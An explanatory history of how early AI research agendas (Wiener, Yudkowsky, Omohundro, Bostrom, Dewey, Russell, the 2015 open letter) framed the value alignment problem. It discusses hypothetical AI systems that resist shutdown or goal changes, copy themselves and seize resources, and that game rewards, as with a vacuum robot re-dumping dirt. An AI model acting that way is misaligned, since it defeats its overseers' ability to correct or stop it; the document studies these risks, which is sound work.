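# How AI research agendas of 2014 to 2016 framed the value alignment problem

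## What did researchers worry about before the phrase "value alignment" existed?

The value alignment problem is how to make a machine's objective match what people want. Researchers began using the phrase late in 2014, and over the next two years several groups wrote research agendas about this problem or closely related ones. These groups included Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley; the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit also in Berkeley. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (June 2016), by a team from Google, OpenAI and two universities, addressed some of the same problems but discussed them in terms of accidents instead of values.

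The worry behind value alignment is much older than the phrase. The mathematician Norbert Wiener described it in print in 1960, and from about 2000 a few writers, most of them outside university computer science, developed it into a set of arguments. These arguments rely on a small number of terms from economics and artificial intelligence.

### Agents, rewards and utilities

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions to reach a goal. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, senses furniture and dirt, and it can drive, suck, empty its bag or return to its dock. The engineer gives it a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each state or action, such as one point for every gram of dirt that enters the bag. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training is a search for the policy that collects the most points over time.

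Suppose a robot earns one point for each gram of dirt it collects, and the floor holds 10 grams. If it cleans the floor and returns to the dock, it earns 10 points. If it keeps dumping the dirt on the carpet and cleaning it up again, for twenty rounds in all, it earns 200. Good training will produce the second policy if the robot is physically able to carry it out. The engineer wanted a clean floor but rewarded collecting dirt, which usually goes along with one.

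A utility function assigns a number to a whole outcome, for instance 1 to "the floor is clean this evening" and 0 to everything else. Economists model a rational agent as maximising expected utility. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products, then takes the action with the highest total. With the clean-floor utility function, the robot gains nothing from the bag trick.

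In a March 2008 talk, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro gave the standard argument for modelling an agent as maximising a utility function (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off by their own lights. Consistent preferences, which a utility function can record, protect an agent from this. People plainly don't fit the model. In *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023) point out that humans are the most generally intelligent species known and do not obviously maximise anything, so the model may not fit every advanced machine either. Nearly all the writers discussed below still use it.

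### Two senses of "values"

In everyday speech, a person's values are moral commitments such as honesty, fairness and care for the weak. In economics, and usually in the agendas of 2014 to 2016, "values" means preferences, or what a person would choose over other options, as expressed by a utility function. These include a taste for tea over coffee or a wish for the neighbour's hedge to die. A robot that perfectly served a spiteful owner's preferences would have the owner's values in the economist's sense, even if what it did was morally wrong.

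Writers in this literature switch between the two senses of "values", often within a paragraph. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, writes of coding "values (or preferences)" into an agent, and soon compares the alternative, learning them, with how children learn values, which most parents would take to involve right and wrong. Omohundro used an even thinner sense when he wrote of a chess robot's "own value system", which contains only chess.

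### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) disputed the assumption that a machine can produce only what its makers put in, and that they can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample was IBM's checkers programs, which scored a move by adding up weighted factors such as pieces gained and mobility. The newer programs also reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weights to fit the games that ended in wins. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, they could beat the person who had programmed them.

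Wiener worried about machines that both have an incomplete account of what people want and act too fast for people to interrupt them. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a learning machine in charge of nuclear weapons. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, so its makers would have to use a war game, and if the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points while the country is destroyed. Wiener also cited the sorcerer's apprentice and "The Monkey's Paw", the W. W. Jacobs story in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. In a sentence that later writers on alignment often quote, he concluded that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt,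 they should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not just a "colorful imitation" of it.

This is the vacuum robot's problem, stated in full a little over fifty years earlier. But the danger in Wiener's account comes mostly from speed. His bottle factory does not prevent the owner from switching it off, but the owner finds out too late. Wiener remarked that slaveholders want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, and that the two are not completely compatible, but he offered this only as an analogy, without a mechanism. He also gave no method for getting the purpose right, beyond asking that human understanding of machines keep pace with their performance.

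A few years later, the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion". He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Nobody examined this condition in much detail for decades.

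### Friendly AI and coherent extrapolated volition

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had no university post, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became MIRI. Its initial aim was to build advanced AI. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) uses "Friendly" as a technical term for a benevolent artificial mind and is about the goal system that would produce one.

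Three years later, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) took up the question of what such a mind should do. It opens with larger-scale versions of the vacuum-robot failure. Developers who train an AI to make humans smile may end up with a utility function best satisfied by covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. An AI that pursues presses of a "reward button" may fill the solar system with ever-larger stored numbers.

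The obvious repair is to write down better goals, and Yudkowsky's case against it is the most durable part of the essay. Picture human motivation as a sum of several hundred components, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on. A designer with ten commandments transfers at best rough copies of the first ten. The machine then optimises the world with complete disregard for the other components: it keeps people from harm, for example, at the cost of their liberty. Human listeners never make this mistake with a short moral code, because they bring the missing components with them. (Yudkowsky added that people do not really run on utility functions, so the picture itself is already a simplification.)

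In 2011 he restated the point as a general thesis that human value is complex, and that a good outcome requires learning from it in detail and inheriting it. *Complexity of Value*, an explanatory page on the forum LessWrong, starts from a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things worth wanting for their own sake. The items do not seem to reduce to one another, and many have no simple definition that a programmer could use. According to the page, nobody can settle the thesis without first settling what makes something valuable at all. But the practical version holds whatever the truth in metaethics, because someone who tries to write the list in code will leave things out.

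Yudkowsky's own proposal was to have the machine work out what people would want if they knew more. In his example, one of two boxes holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, wrongly guesses that it is in box A, and asks for that box. Giving him box A would respect his decision but wouldn't get him the diamond. Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts. Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to humanity as a whole. Yudkowsky describes it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and were closer to the people we would like to be. It counts only where the wishes of different people converge.

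He added some rough measures of how far to trust the result. "Spread" is unpredictability in what a person would want, "muddle" is self-contradiction in those wishes, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are today. Distance and spread should weaken an instruction to act much faster than a prohibition. When the uncertainty grows too large, the young AI should stop guessing and call a programmer or shut down. He meant the procedure only as a starting point, which humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace with something else.

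Yudkowsky's proposal is an ambitious answer to Wiener, but it leaves the central part mostly unspecified. He describes the step that turns a brain scan into a volition as "something complicated". Burden and colleagues observe that he also left open how much agreement counts as coherence, and they read the idea as a design philosophy more than a blueprint. Ten years later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) still treated it as a candidate for the best solution, but in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* he thought it might be so hard to implement that researchers should look for worse ideas that were easier to build.

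### Why the wrong goal would be hard to take back

Omohundro (2008) supplied the mechanism that Wiener lacked. In *The Basic AI Drives*, he argued that a machine with harmless goals can still be harmful, using the example of a chess-playing robot.

The robot picks actions by their predicted effect on its goal. A future in which someone has unplugged it contains no more chess. Any available action that prevents the unplugging therefore scores higher than one that permits it, and the robot takes it. Nothing in this requires fear or a survival instinct. The same calculation favours copying itself to other machines and acquiring space, energy and matter, since more resources mean more or better chess. It also favours guarding the goal: a later version of the robot with a different utility function would play less chess, so the present version has reason to prevent the change. (Omohundro allowed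 some odd exceptions. An agent might, for instance, deliberately adopt a taste for revenge and advertise it as a deterrent.)

Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". This definition leaves room for designers to counteract them, but in the talk he judged it hopeless to try to stop a system from improving itself, because a capable system would treat each barrier as a problem to solve.

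This makes a mistake in the objective harder to correct. Wiener's factory owner could have stopped the line and corrected the program if he had noticed in time. Omohundro's robot would resist being stopped or having its goal changed, so its designers may have to get the goal right the first time.

Critics have objected to the chess example in particular. *The Fantasies Around Basic AI Drives* (2018), from the Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University, argued that an optimising algorithm has no meaning outside the search space its designers define. A chess program searches over chess moves, and no legal move can stop someone from unplugging the computer. This is true of chess programs, however much computing power they have. But it does not apply to the system Omohundro described, which by assumption can predict what happens when somebody unplugs it and can act in the room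 where the plug is. The disagreement is therefore about whether people will build agents with those abilities, which is an empirical question about engineering that a thought experiment cannot settle.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, made the argument more precise. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge, whereas people file tax returns for good instrumental reasons without any drive to do so. His "instrumental convergence thesis" holds that agents with a wide range of final goals will probably pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including self-preservation. He added the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This second thesis counters a hope Wiener's readers might have had, that a clever enough machine would see for itself which purposes are decent. It is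 hard to deny if intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, as Bostrom defined it. But it is a claim about what is possible, and does not show that the machines people build will have alien goals.

### Learning the goal

Omohundro thought one part of the problem was easy to solve. A chess robot whose utility is the number in its win counter could increase that number without winning. He told his audience that this flaw would disappear if the designer wrote the utility function in terms of what should happen in the world. But nobody had said how to write "the floor is clean", let alone "people are well off", in terms a machine can compute.

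Daniel Dewey's answer, in *Learning What to Value* (2011), was to leave the utility function unknown. He began from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Whatever its designers hope the reward stands for, such an agent's goal is the reward, and that does not match human goals. Dewey's alternative, the value learner, holds many candidate utility functions at once and weighs them by evidence. In simplified notation it chooses the action

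$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_h P_1(h \mid a) \sum_U P_2(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here *h* is a complete history of what the agent does and observes, P₁ is the probability of that history if the agent takes action *a*, and P₂ is the probability, given the history, that *U* is the right utility function.

For example, the vacuum robot might have two candidate goals, "dirt in the bag" and "clean floor", each scored from 0 to 1. Endlessly tipping out the dirt and re-cleaning scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, while cleaning once and docking scores 0.1 and 1. If the evidence leaves the two goals equally likely, tipping has an expected utility of 0.5 and docking 0.55. If the owner then complains about the carpet, and this raises the probability of "clean floor" to 0.9, tipping falls to 0.1 and docking rises to 0.91.

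The design is attractive because no one has to write out a complete list of human values in advance. But someone must still specify, in P₂, what counts as evidence about the right utility function and how strongly it counts. If P₂ treats a silent owner as satisfied, the robot has an incentive to keep the owner quiet. Dewey defined the agent on paper but did not build a working system.

Bostrom named this difficulty the "value-loading problem." A footnote in his 2012 paper mentions it and cites Dewey and Yudkowsky for preliminary notes. His book *Superintelligence*, published in the summer of 2014, devotes a chapter to it. In its example, a programmer wants an AI to promote happiness. No programming language has "happiness" as a basic term, so the programmer must define it, then define the words in that definition, and so on down to mathematical operators and the contents of memory registers.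 Philosophers have not managed to define happiness, so the book surveys ways to give a machine a goal without spelling it out, including value learning. In his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Yudkowsky called value loading the most important issue in the subject of superintelligence.

### Machine ethics, a neighbouring field

Philosophers and some computer scientists had meanwhile developed the field of machine ethics, whose best-known book is *Moral Machines* (2008) by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Wallach and Allen asked how a robot or program could make moral decisions. They compared "top-down" designs, in which engineers implement an ethical theory or a set of rules, with "bottom-up" ones, in which the machine acquires moral behaviour through learning or evolution. In this field, "values" meant moral values in the everyday sense. Much of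 the work focused on machines of the near future, and a system could count as a success if it handled the cases in its own domain acceptably.

The two literatures overlapped at the edges. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, presented machine ethicists with Yudkowsky's proposal to build a system that discovers which goals people would want on reflection, as an alternative to programming in any particular moral theory. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* names both subjects in its title and again argues that human values are difficult to specify. The two literatures still differed in emphasis. A machine ethicist could reasonably ask which moral theory a care robot should follow. Yudkowsky thought that question should come later, because choosing the right goal doesn't help a designer who cannot make a powerful system pursue any intended goal.

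### The position in mid-2014

This early work appeared outside the main machine-learning venues. Yudkowsky published his essays through his own institute. Omohundro and Dewey presented their papers at conferences on artificial general intelligence, then a small community, and Bostrom's 2012 article appeared in *Minds and Machines*, a philosophy journal. Little had been written on value learning in particular. In *Superintelligence 21*, the organiser of an online reading group on Bostrom's book told members that Dewey's paper was the main thing anyone in AI safety had written about it.

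Some of the neglect was hostile. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled that he had expected audiences at his early lectures to start designing safe systems, but some members stood up, red in the face, and shouted him down. This is his recollection, and a sceptic in the room might have remembered a speculative talk about machines nobody knew how to build. Mainstream researchers already had a relevant tool, inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward function that would explain an agent's observed behaviour, but they had developed it to model people and animals and to teach robots by demonstration. Stuart Russell, who had helped invent it, did not publish his essay connecting it to these safety concerns until late that year.

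## Who first spoke of the "value alignment problem", and what did they mean by it?

Russell, co-author of the standard textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, began his essay as a reply to a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier. Edge, a website that publishes conversations among scientists and writers, posted the talk on 14 November 2014, and its editor invited replies of up to 500 words. In the talk, *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argued that the fear of machines taking over was a religious idea that didn't belong in engineering. He thought it distracted people from real harms, such as the harm to human translators, who get no pay when translation software uses their work.

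Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, opened with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the hope of drawing power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction the next day. The anecdote shows that a confident expert can be wrong, but not how often this happens, and Russell did not rest his case on it. He asked only for a convincing argument that the danger was more than infinitesimally likely. He thought many of the other commenters were answering bad arguments, about machines that become conscious or turn evil, and ignoring better ones from Omohundro and Bostrom.

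Russell's own argument assumes only a machine that makes good decisions, meaning decisions with high expected utility under a utility function that a human designer presumably wrote. That function may not match "the values of the human race", which are hard to pin down, and Russell shared Omohundro's view that a capable system will protect itself and gather resources. He proposed changing the goal of AI research from pure intelligence to intelligence "provably aligned with human values". Near the end, he wrote that researchers will have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for relatively unintelligent systems that operate around people. He used the phrase, which later caught on, only once and did not define it.

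The date of Russell's comment matters for deciding who coined the phrase. Bibliographies give 14 November, but that is the date of Lanier's talk, and the comment probably went up some days later. MIRI (2014) was already answering the Edge conversation on 18 November. Online readers were sharing Russell's comment in the week of 24 November, and one of them regretted that it had appeared much later than the others. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, England, followed on 8 December. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reprinted the main passages as a description of its own position.

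### What happens to the variables that an objective leaves out

Russell's main technical point in the comment was that if a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the rest "to extreme values". If people care about one of those remaining variables, he wrote, they may strongly dislike the solution. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp.

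Two variables are enough to show how it works. Imagine a controller at a dam that divides 100 units of water a day between farms, which get *x*, and the river downstream, which gets *y*. People care about both, and each extra unit matters a little less to them than the one before:

$$x + y = 100, \qquad V = \sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$$

The designer was thinking about farms and told the controller to maximise *x*.

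| Farms (x) | River (y) | Controller's score | Worth to people (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 95 | 5 | 95 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The best possible controller dries up the river and leaves people worse off than when they started, although its software has no bug and its score is perfect. A clumsy controller that only gets from the first row to the second makes everyone better off, so its designer would reasonably conclude that the objective was good. Because a better controller can do more harm with the same objective, Russell objected to a field that spent billions a year on improving decisions "irrespective of the utility function chosen".

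A designer who notices the river can add a rule that it must get at least 25 units. The controller then gives the farms 75, and *V* is 13.7, close to the best available. But if the controller can also pump from an aquifer that nobody mentioned, it will pump the aquifer dry. Each added rule protects only the variables that someone remembered. Yudkowsky had made much the same point with his hundreds of components of human motivation, but Russell used terms familiar to any engineer who had taken a course on optimisation.

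Russell's word "often" is an important qualification. The river loses water because it shares a supply with the farms. If the two had separate supplies, the controller would have no reason to touch the river. The river also loses water because the farms' score rises without limit. If the farms could use only 60 units and the score stopped rising there, the controller would gain nothing by taking the other 40. The argument's force therefore depends on how much of what people care about competes with the machine's objective for some shared resource. Very little competes with a thermostat's objective, but nearly everything may compete with the objective of a system that can acquire energy, money and computers in the way Omohundro described.

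Lanier objected to this in his talk. He imagined cheap, 3D-printed assassination drones and asked whether it mattered if teenagers or an algorithm directed them. He thought the danger lay in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and that worrying about the algorithm was "totally misdirected". His objection is fair for drones, which are dangerous whoever directs them, but weaker for the dam, where the objective determines whether the valves cause harm. Russell also counted an Internet connection as a sufficient actuator, because it reaches billions of screens and most of the world's infrastructure. He noted a few weeks later that people affect the world with words.

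### The Puerto Rico slides

Russell said so at a conference in San Juan whose attendees included the founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Wendell Wallach. The programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists his talk in an opening session of overviews on the morning of Saturday 3 January. The organisers admitted no journalists and shared talks only with the speakers' permission, but they published his slides. The conference also led to the open letter and research priorities of January 2015.

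Russell, in *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, described the problem with better AI as a machine that is "incredibly good at achieving something other than what we *really* want". His examples of "value misalignment" were instructions to calculate pi, make paper clips and cure cancer. Pi is the clearest example because it has no last digit, so the machine would never have enough computing power. He put machines whose goals match those of "a nefarious subgroup" on a separate slide, headed "Misuse", and grouped that problem with synthetic biology and nuclear fission. Russell thus used "value misalignment" to mean a mismatch that nobody intended.

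In the slides, Russell proposed "provably beneficial" AI and went through several ways to achieve it. Engineers could seal the system off from its environment, though not completely if it is to be useful. They could restrict it to answering questions, but he wondered whether a superintelligent question-answerer could work without an agent inside it directing its computations. They could have one superintelligent system check the design of the next, which helps only if checking a decision-maker is easier than making decisions of the same quality. The next slide is headed "Value alignment". In January 2015, Russell used the term for one line of research among several, which was to have the machine learn what people want.

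One of the two methods Russell proposed was inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which he had helped invent for inferring rewards from behaviour. He hoped for theorems about "probably approximately aligned learning". The phrase plays on "probably approximately correct" learning, a branch of computer science concerned with proving how many examples a program needs before its answer is very likely to be nearly right. This helps answer some early readers of the Edge comment, who pointed out that no one can prove anything about "human values" when "human" has no mathematical definition. Such a theorem would show only that the error is very likely to be small, provided its assumptions about how people behave are true.

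Russell's other method was "cooperative IRL", which treats the person and the machine as players in one game. He wanted to find reward functions whose Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, give people the best payoff. The machine would start with a broad range of guesses about human payoffs and would be risk-averse, so Russell expected it to explore cautiously. Berkeley researchers published a formal version of cooperative IRL in 2016, with a different set-up.

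Suppose a robot finds a heap of old papers on a desk. It thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the owner would like them gone, a benefit of 1, and a 10 per cent chance that they are the only copy of a manuscript, a loss of 5. Throwing them out gains 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so a robot that is indifferent to risk does so. A robot that counts losses double gets 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, so it leaves the papers until it has asked. But if it never considers that they might be a manuscript, it throws them out without asking, which is the same problem as the forgotten aquifer in the dam example. This is presumably why Russell wanted the robot's guesses to cover a broad range of possibilities.

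He listed the obvious difficulties: people are irrational, inconsistent and weak-willed, and their values differ between individuals and cultures. He weighed these against the vast record of what people do and how others react to it, and against the fact that even unintelligent systems need value alignment if they operate around people. Below this he wrote "Moral philosophy as a major industry".

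A few slides later, Russell answered people who might call him a Luddite. Solving the problem should be part of AI in the way that containment is part of fusion research, he wrote, and "It isn't 'Ethics of AI', it's common sense!" These remarks are in tension, though they are compatible. Fusion engineers don't need an ethicist to tell them to contain the plasma, and Russell thought a machine that does what nobody wants was likewise a bad machine. But anyone building a machine that does what people want has to decide what to do when they disagree, and which of their choices are mistakes, two questions philosophers have long worked on.

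### Coffee, tea and the domestic robot

Russell gave his most informal account of value alignment in his reply to Edge's 2015 annual question, about machines that think. His central claim was that "being better at making decisions is not the same as making better decisions". AI had inherited from economics, statistics and operations research the habit of treating the utility function as given from outside. When a system pursues a bad objective and does something stupid, its engineers say that the decision was fine and the objective was wrong. Russell replied that nobody accepts this excuse from a person, and that people expect one another to learn what is desirable as well as what is true.

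In Russell's example, a domestic robot watches its owner make coffee each morning and learns that coffee is desirable in some circumstances. Russell noted that the robot does not come to want coffee itself. It learns its part in a joint problem whose aim is for the person to get what he or she values. If an engineer simply copied the owner's reward function into the robot, the robot would want coffee for itself and compete with the owner for it.

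He gave several reasons to expect success. He said that machines can learn from the record of human behaviour and share what they learn about the values people hold in common, and that companies will have to solve the problem before they can sell household robots and self-driving cars. A cautious machine that started with very broad guesses about human values would talk with people at length, and read their literature and history, before it did anything serious. He also thought learning human values did not look intrinsically harder than learning how the rest of the world works.

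This last claim is the most doubtful. A machine's weather forecast can be checked against the next day's weather, but if the machine correctly predicts that its owner will have a fourth coffee at midnight, that doesn't show whether he wanted it or gave in to it, and more observation of the same kind won't settle the matter. Russell's record of human attitudes helps, since people complain about their own habits, but the machine then has to determine which of their statements are reliable.

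Lanier raised another difficulty when discussing shopping and films. He argued that a recommendation engine learns from choices it has already influenced, so nobody can separate measurement from manipulation. The same would apply to a household robot that learned its owner's tastes while deciding what to put in the cupboard. Russell admitted that researchers did not know how far improvements in decision-making would magnify small errors in value alignment, and the lower rows of the dam table concern the same question.

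The robot in the kitchen learns preferences, which are "values" in the economist's sense. Yet in the same short text Russell wrote of "the broad system of human values" and predicted that moral philosophy would become a key industry, which sounds much more like the everyday sense. Readers took it that way, and he later regretted the word. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, quotes Russell's 2019 book, which explains that he meant the technical sense, in which value measures the desirability of anything "from pizza to paradise", and that it would be better to speak of preferences. Other researchers meant something narrower. *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem* (2017), an article on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, reported that people in AI, when pressed, usually said they meant the values of the user, whereas Russell had spoken of the human race.

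### Who coined the phrase?

Many accounts credit Russell with the term. Arbital's *AI alignment*, a page on a wiki where Yudkowsky explained his ideas about AI, says Russell coined "value alignment problem". The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Value Alignment Problem*, a description of a research project in Britain, says only that Russell "has called this the value alignment problem", which leaves open who coined it. These accounts add little to the Edge comment, since their writers may have relied on it.

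The phrase is older. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, a paper from a symposium on safe learning agents, started from the principal-agent problem in economics, in which one party delegates work to another whose aims differ. In their version, the principal was a user and the agent was a machine with a limited range of perceptions and actions. They worked out conditions under which the user could trust the machine, and proved that a designer can always create those conditions. By 2004, a paper at another symposium had discussed aligning an agent's objective function with human utility. This is recognisably the same problem, but with one user and no danger to humanity. Few people cited the 2002 paper, and no one has shown that Russell took the phrase from it.

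The rest of the evidence comes from Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI. He remembered Russell suggesting the term "alignment" to the institute in 2014, before anyone used it publicly. He also reported firmer evidence from the drafts of MIRI's research agenda, which still said "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and said "aligned AI" by 20 November. Some earlier drafts had used phrases such as "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers". If Russell's comment appeared several days after 14 November, MIRI had little time to take the word from it, which fits Bensinger's memory of a private suggestion. But MIRI could still have borrowed the word in the last few days, or MIRI and Russell could both have picked it up in the same conversations.

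The evidence against Russell having coined the name is a single second-hand report. Someone who had hosted Russell at an event wrote that he asked him directly, and that Russell said he did not coin it. Russell may have been thinking of the 2002 paper, of a colleague, or of the shorter phrase "the alignment problem". The report doesn't show which. The written record supports the more modest claim that Russell's comment is the earliest text in which people who have searched have found the full phrase "the value alignment problem" as a name for this worry, and that it made the phrase known.

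### How "value alignment" became "alignment"

MIRI adopted "alignment" and dropped "value". Bensinger said the main reason was fear that people would equate the whole problem with value learning, which was only one part of MIRI's agenda. For instance, a machine might also need to accept correction while its values were still wrong. In his own view, "value alignment" can also suggest two parties reconciling their values, as in a marriage, when a machine may have nothing that people would ordinarily call values. Moreover, Yudkowsky already used "values" to mean what humanity truly prefers.

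On Arbital, Yudkowsky and his colleagues for some time called the whole subject "value alignment theory", and many page titles there still use the phrase. They used "value" as a placeholder for whatever the speaker thinks the future should contain, a much wider meaning than personal taste. Arbital's main page later used "AI alignment" for the whole subject and "value alignment" for the sub-problem of matching a machine's preferences to human ones.

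The Arbital page also explains the word "alignment", which is meant to suggest pointing, as a rocket has to point in some direction once it is built. "Control problem", Bostrom's term, sounds as if the rocket were already heading the wrong way and someone had to force it back on course. "AI safety" suggests a separate speciality, whereas nobody has a theory of "bridge safety" apart from the theory of how to build bridges. Russell had made the same argument using the example of fusion and containment, and this may be the point on which he and MIRI agreed most closely.

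The shorter term "alignment" took several years to become standard. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher whose blog was an important source of ideas about training safe systems, still preferred "AI control" for the problem of keeping systems from competently pursuing the wrong thing. He later renamed the blog "AI Alignment". In April 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, started a newsletter with "alignment" in its title, and that July the Alignment Forum opened as a website for technical discussion. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* introduced the term to general readers in October 2020.

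Russell's terminology changed differently. He kept the heading "Value alignment" in a later set of slides, *AI: The Story So Far*, and asked "What exactly does Values 'R Us sell?" The subtitle of his 2019 book includes "the problem of control", the term that was described as adversarial on Arbital. In February 2025 he spoke about "provably beneficial AI" at Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, according to the institute's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*.

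University courses still use the term "value alignment" and now teach its ambiguity. *Value Alignment* (Hu, 2026), a set of slides for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, defines it as designing AI agents that do what people really want. Hu then distinguishes what people intend, what they prefer and what would be in their best interest, and adds a further interpretation, that the agent should do what is morally right.

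## What did the 2015 open letter and its research priorities say about values?

Eight days after Russell showed his "Value alignment" slide in San Juan, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter on AI research, with Russell among the first signatories. The letter is four paragraphs long and contains neither the word "values" nor "alignment". Both ideas appear in a single paragraph of a longer document that the institute attached to the letter. People often confuse the two texts, partly because they share a title, which Russell and two colleagues later also used for a magazine version of the longer document.

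The letter was public by 11 January 2015, when CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reproduced its full text and Galef's *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015) announced it. The web page that now carries the letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), gives its publication date as 28 October 2015, which would place it after the grants it inspired.

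### What the signatories agreed to

The letter's signatories wrote that AI researchers had concentrated for about 20 years on building agents that make good decisions. The results had become commercially valuable, which brought in more money and led to further progress. Until then, the field had worked largely on techniques that are "neutral with respect to purpose". The signatories wanted more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", by which they meant that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do".

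The letter's remark about neutrality is a mild version of Russell's complaint that researchers improved decisions regardless of the utility function. The letter's remedy is much vaguer than his, covering both a car that stays on the road and a superintelligence that shares human preferences. The letter does not mention superintelligence, and it describes dangers only as "potential pitfalls".

This vagueness helps explain the range of people who signed. CSER counted over 70 names on the first day, including Tom Dietterich, president of the main American association of AI researchers (AAAI), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the three founders of DeepMind, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bostrom and Yudkowsky. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories also includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and later a well-known sceptic about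 AI catastrophe. Over 8,000 people had signed by early 2016, and the page now shows 11,251 signatures. Signing is good evidence that someone thought this kind of research worthwhile, but almost none of what they thought a machine's values should be, or whether machines would need any.

The institute asked for much more in its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is strong public support for it. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

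### Verification, validity, security and control

The attached document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, is more specific than the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted it with help from several others. Daniel Dewey had proposed the value learner in 2011, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute. The usually cited version is dated 23 January 2015, slightly later than the letter.

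"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" separates short-term priorities from long-term ones. The short-term list covers jobs and economic policy, then law and ethics (who pays when a driverless car crashes, whether governments should ban autonomous weapons), then computer science. The long-term list is about systems that could surpass people at most cognitive tasks. The paper does not claim that such systems are close. It argues that a more than negligible chance of them is enough to justify a modest investment, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen. It also repeats Russell's story about Rutherford and "moonshine".

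The computer science in both lists has the same four headings.

| Heading | Question | Short-term example | Long-term addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | "Did I build the system right?" | Proving that a self-driving car's software obeys formal constraints | Systems that modify themselves many times over |
| Validity | "Did I build the right system?" | A robot vacuum that meets its specification and still misbehaves | Learned concepts in unfamiliar situations; values |
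| Security | How can engineers stop people from manipulating the system? | Detecting intrusions and malware | "Containers" for an AI system that might do harm |
| Control | "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?" | Passing control of a car between software and driver | Systems that do not resist correction or shutdown |

Verification aims at theorems of this form:

$$\text{environment satisfies } \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behaviour satisfies } \psi$$

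Here φ stands for the assumptions about the world and ψ for the requirements. Validity covers what can go wrong even when the theorem is true. Suppose engineers prove that their car never hits another vehicle (ψ) if other drivers stop at red lights (φ). If a lorry runs a red light and the car hits it, the proof is still correct, but the assumption was false. The car could also meet the requirement by never leaving the garage, in which case the requirement was wrong.

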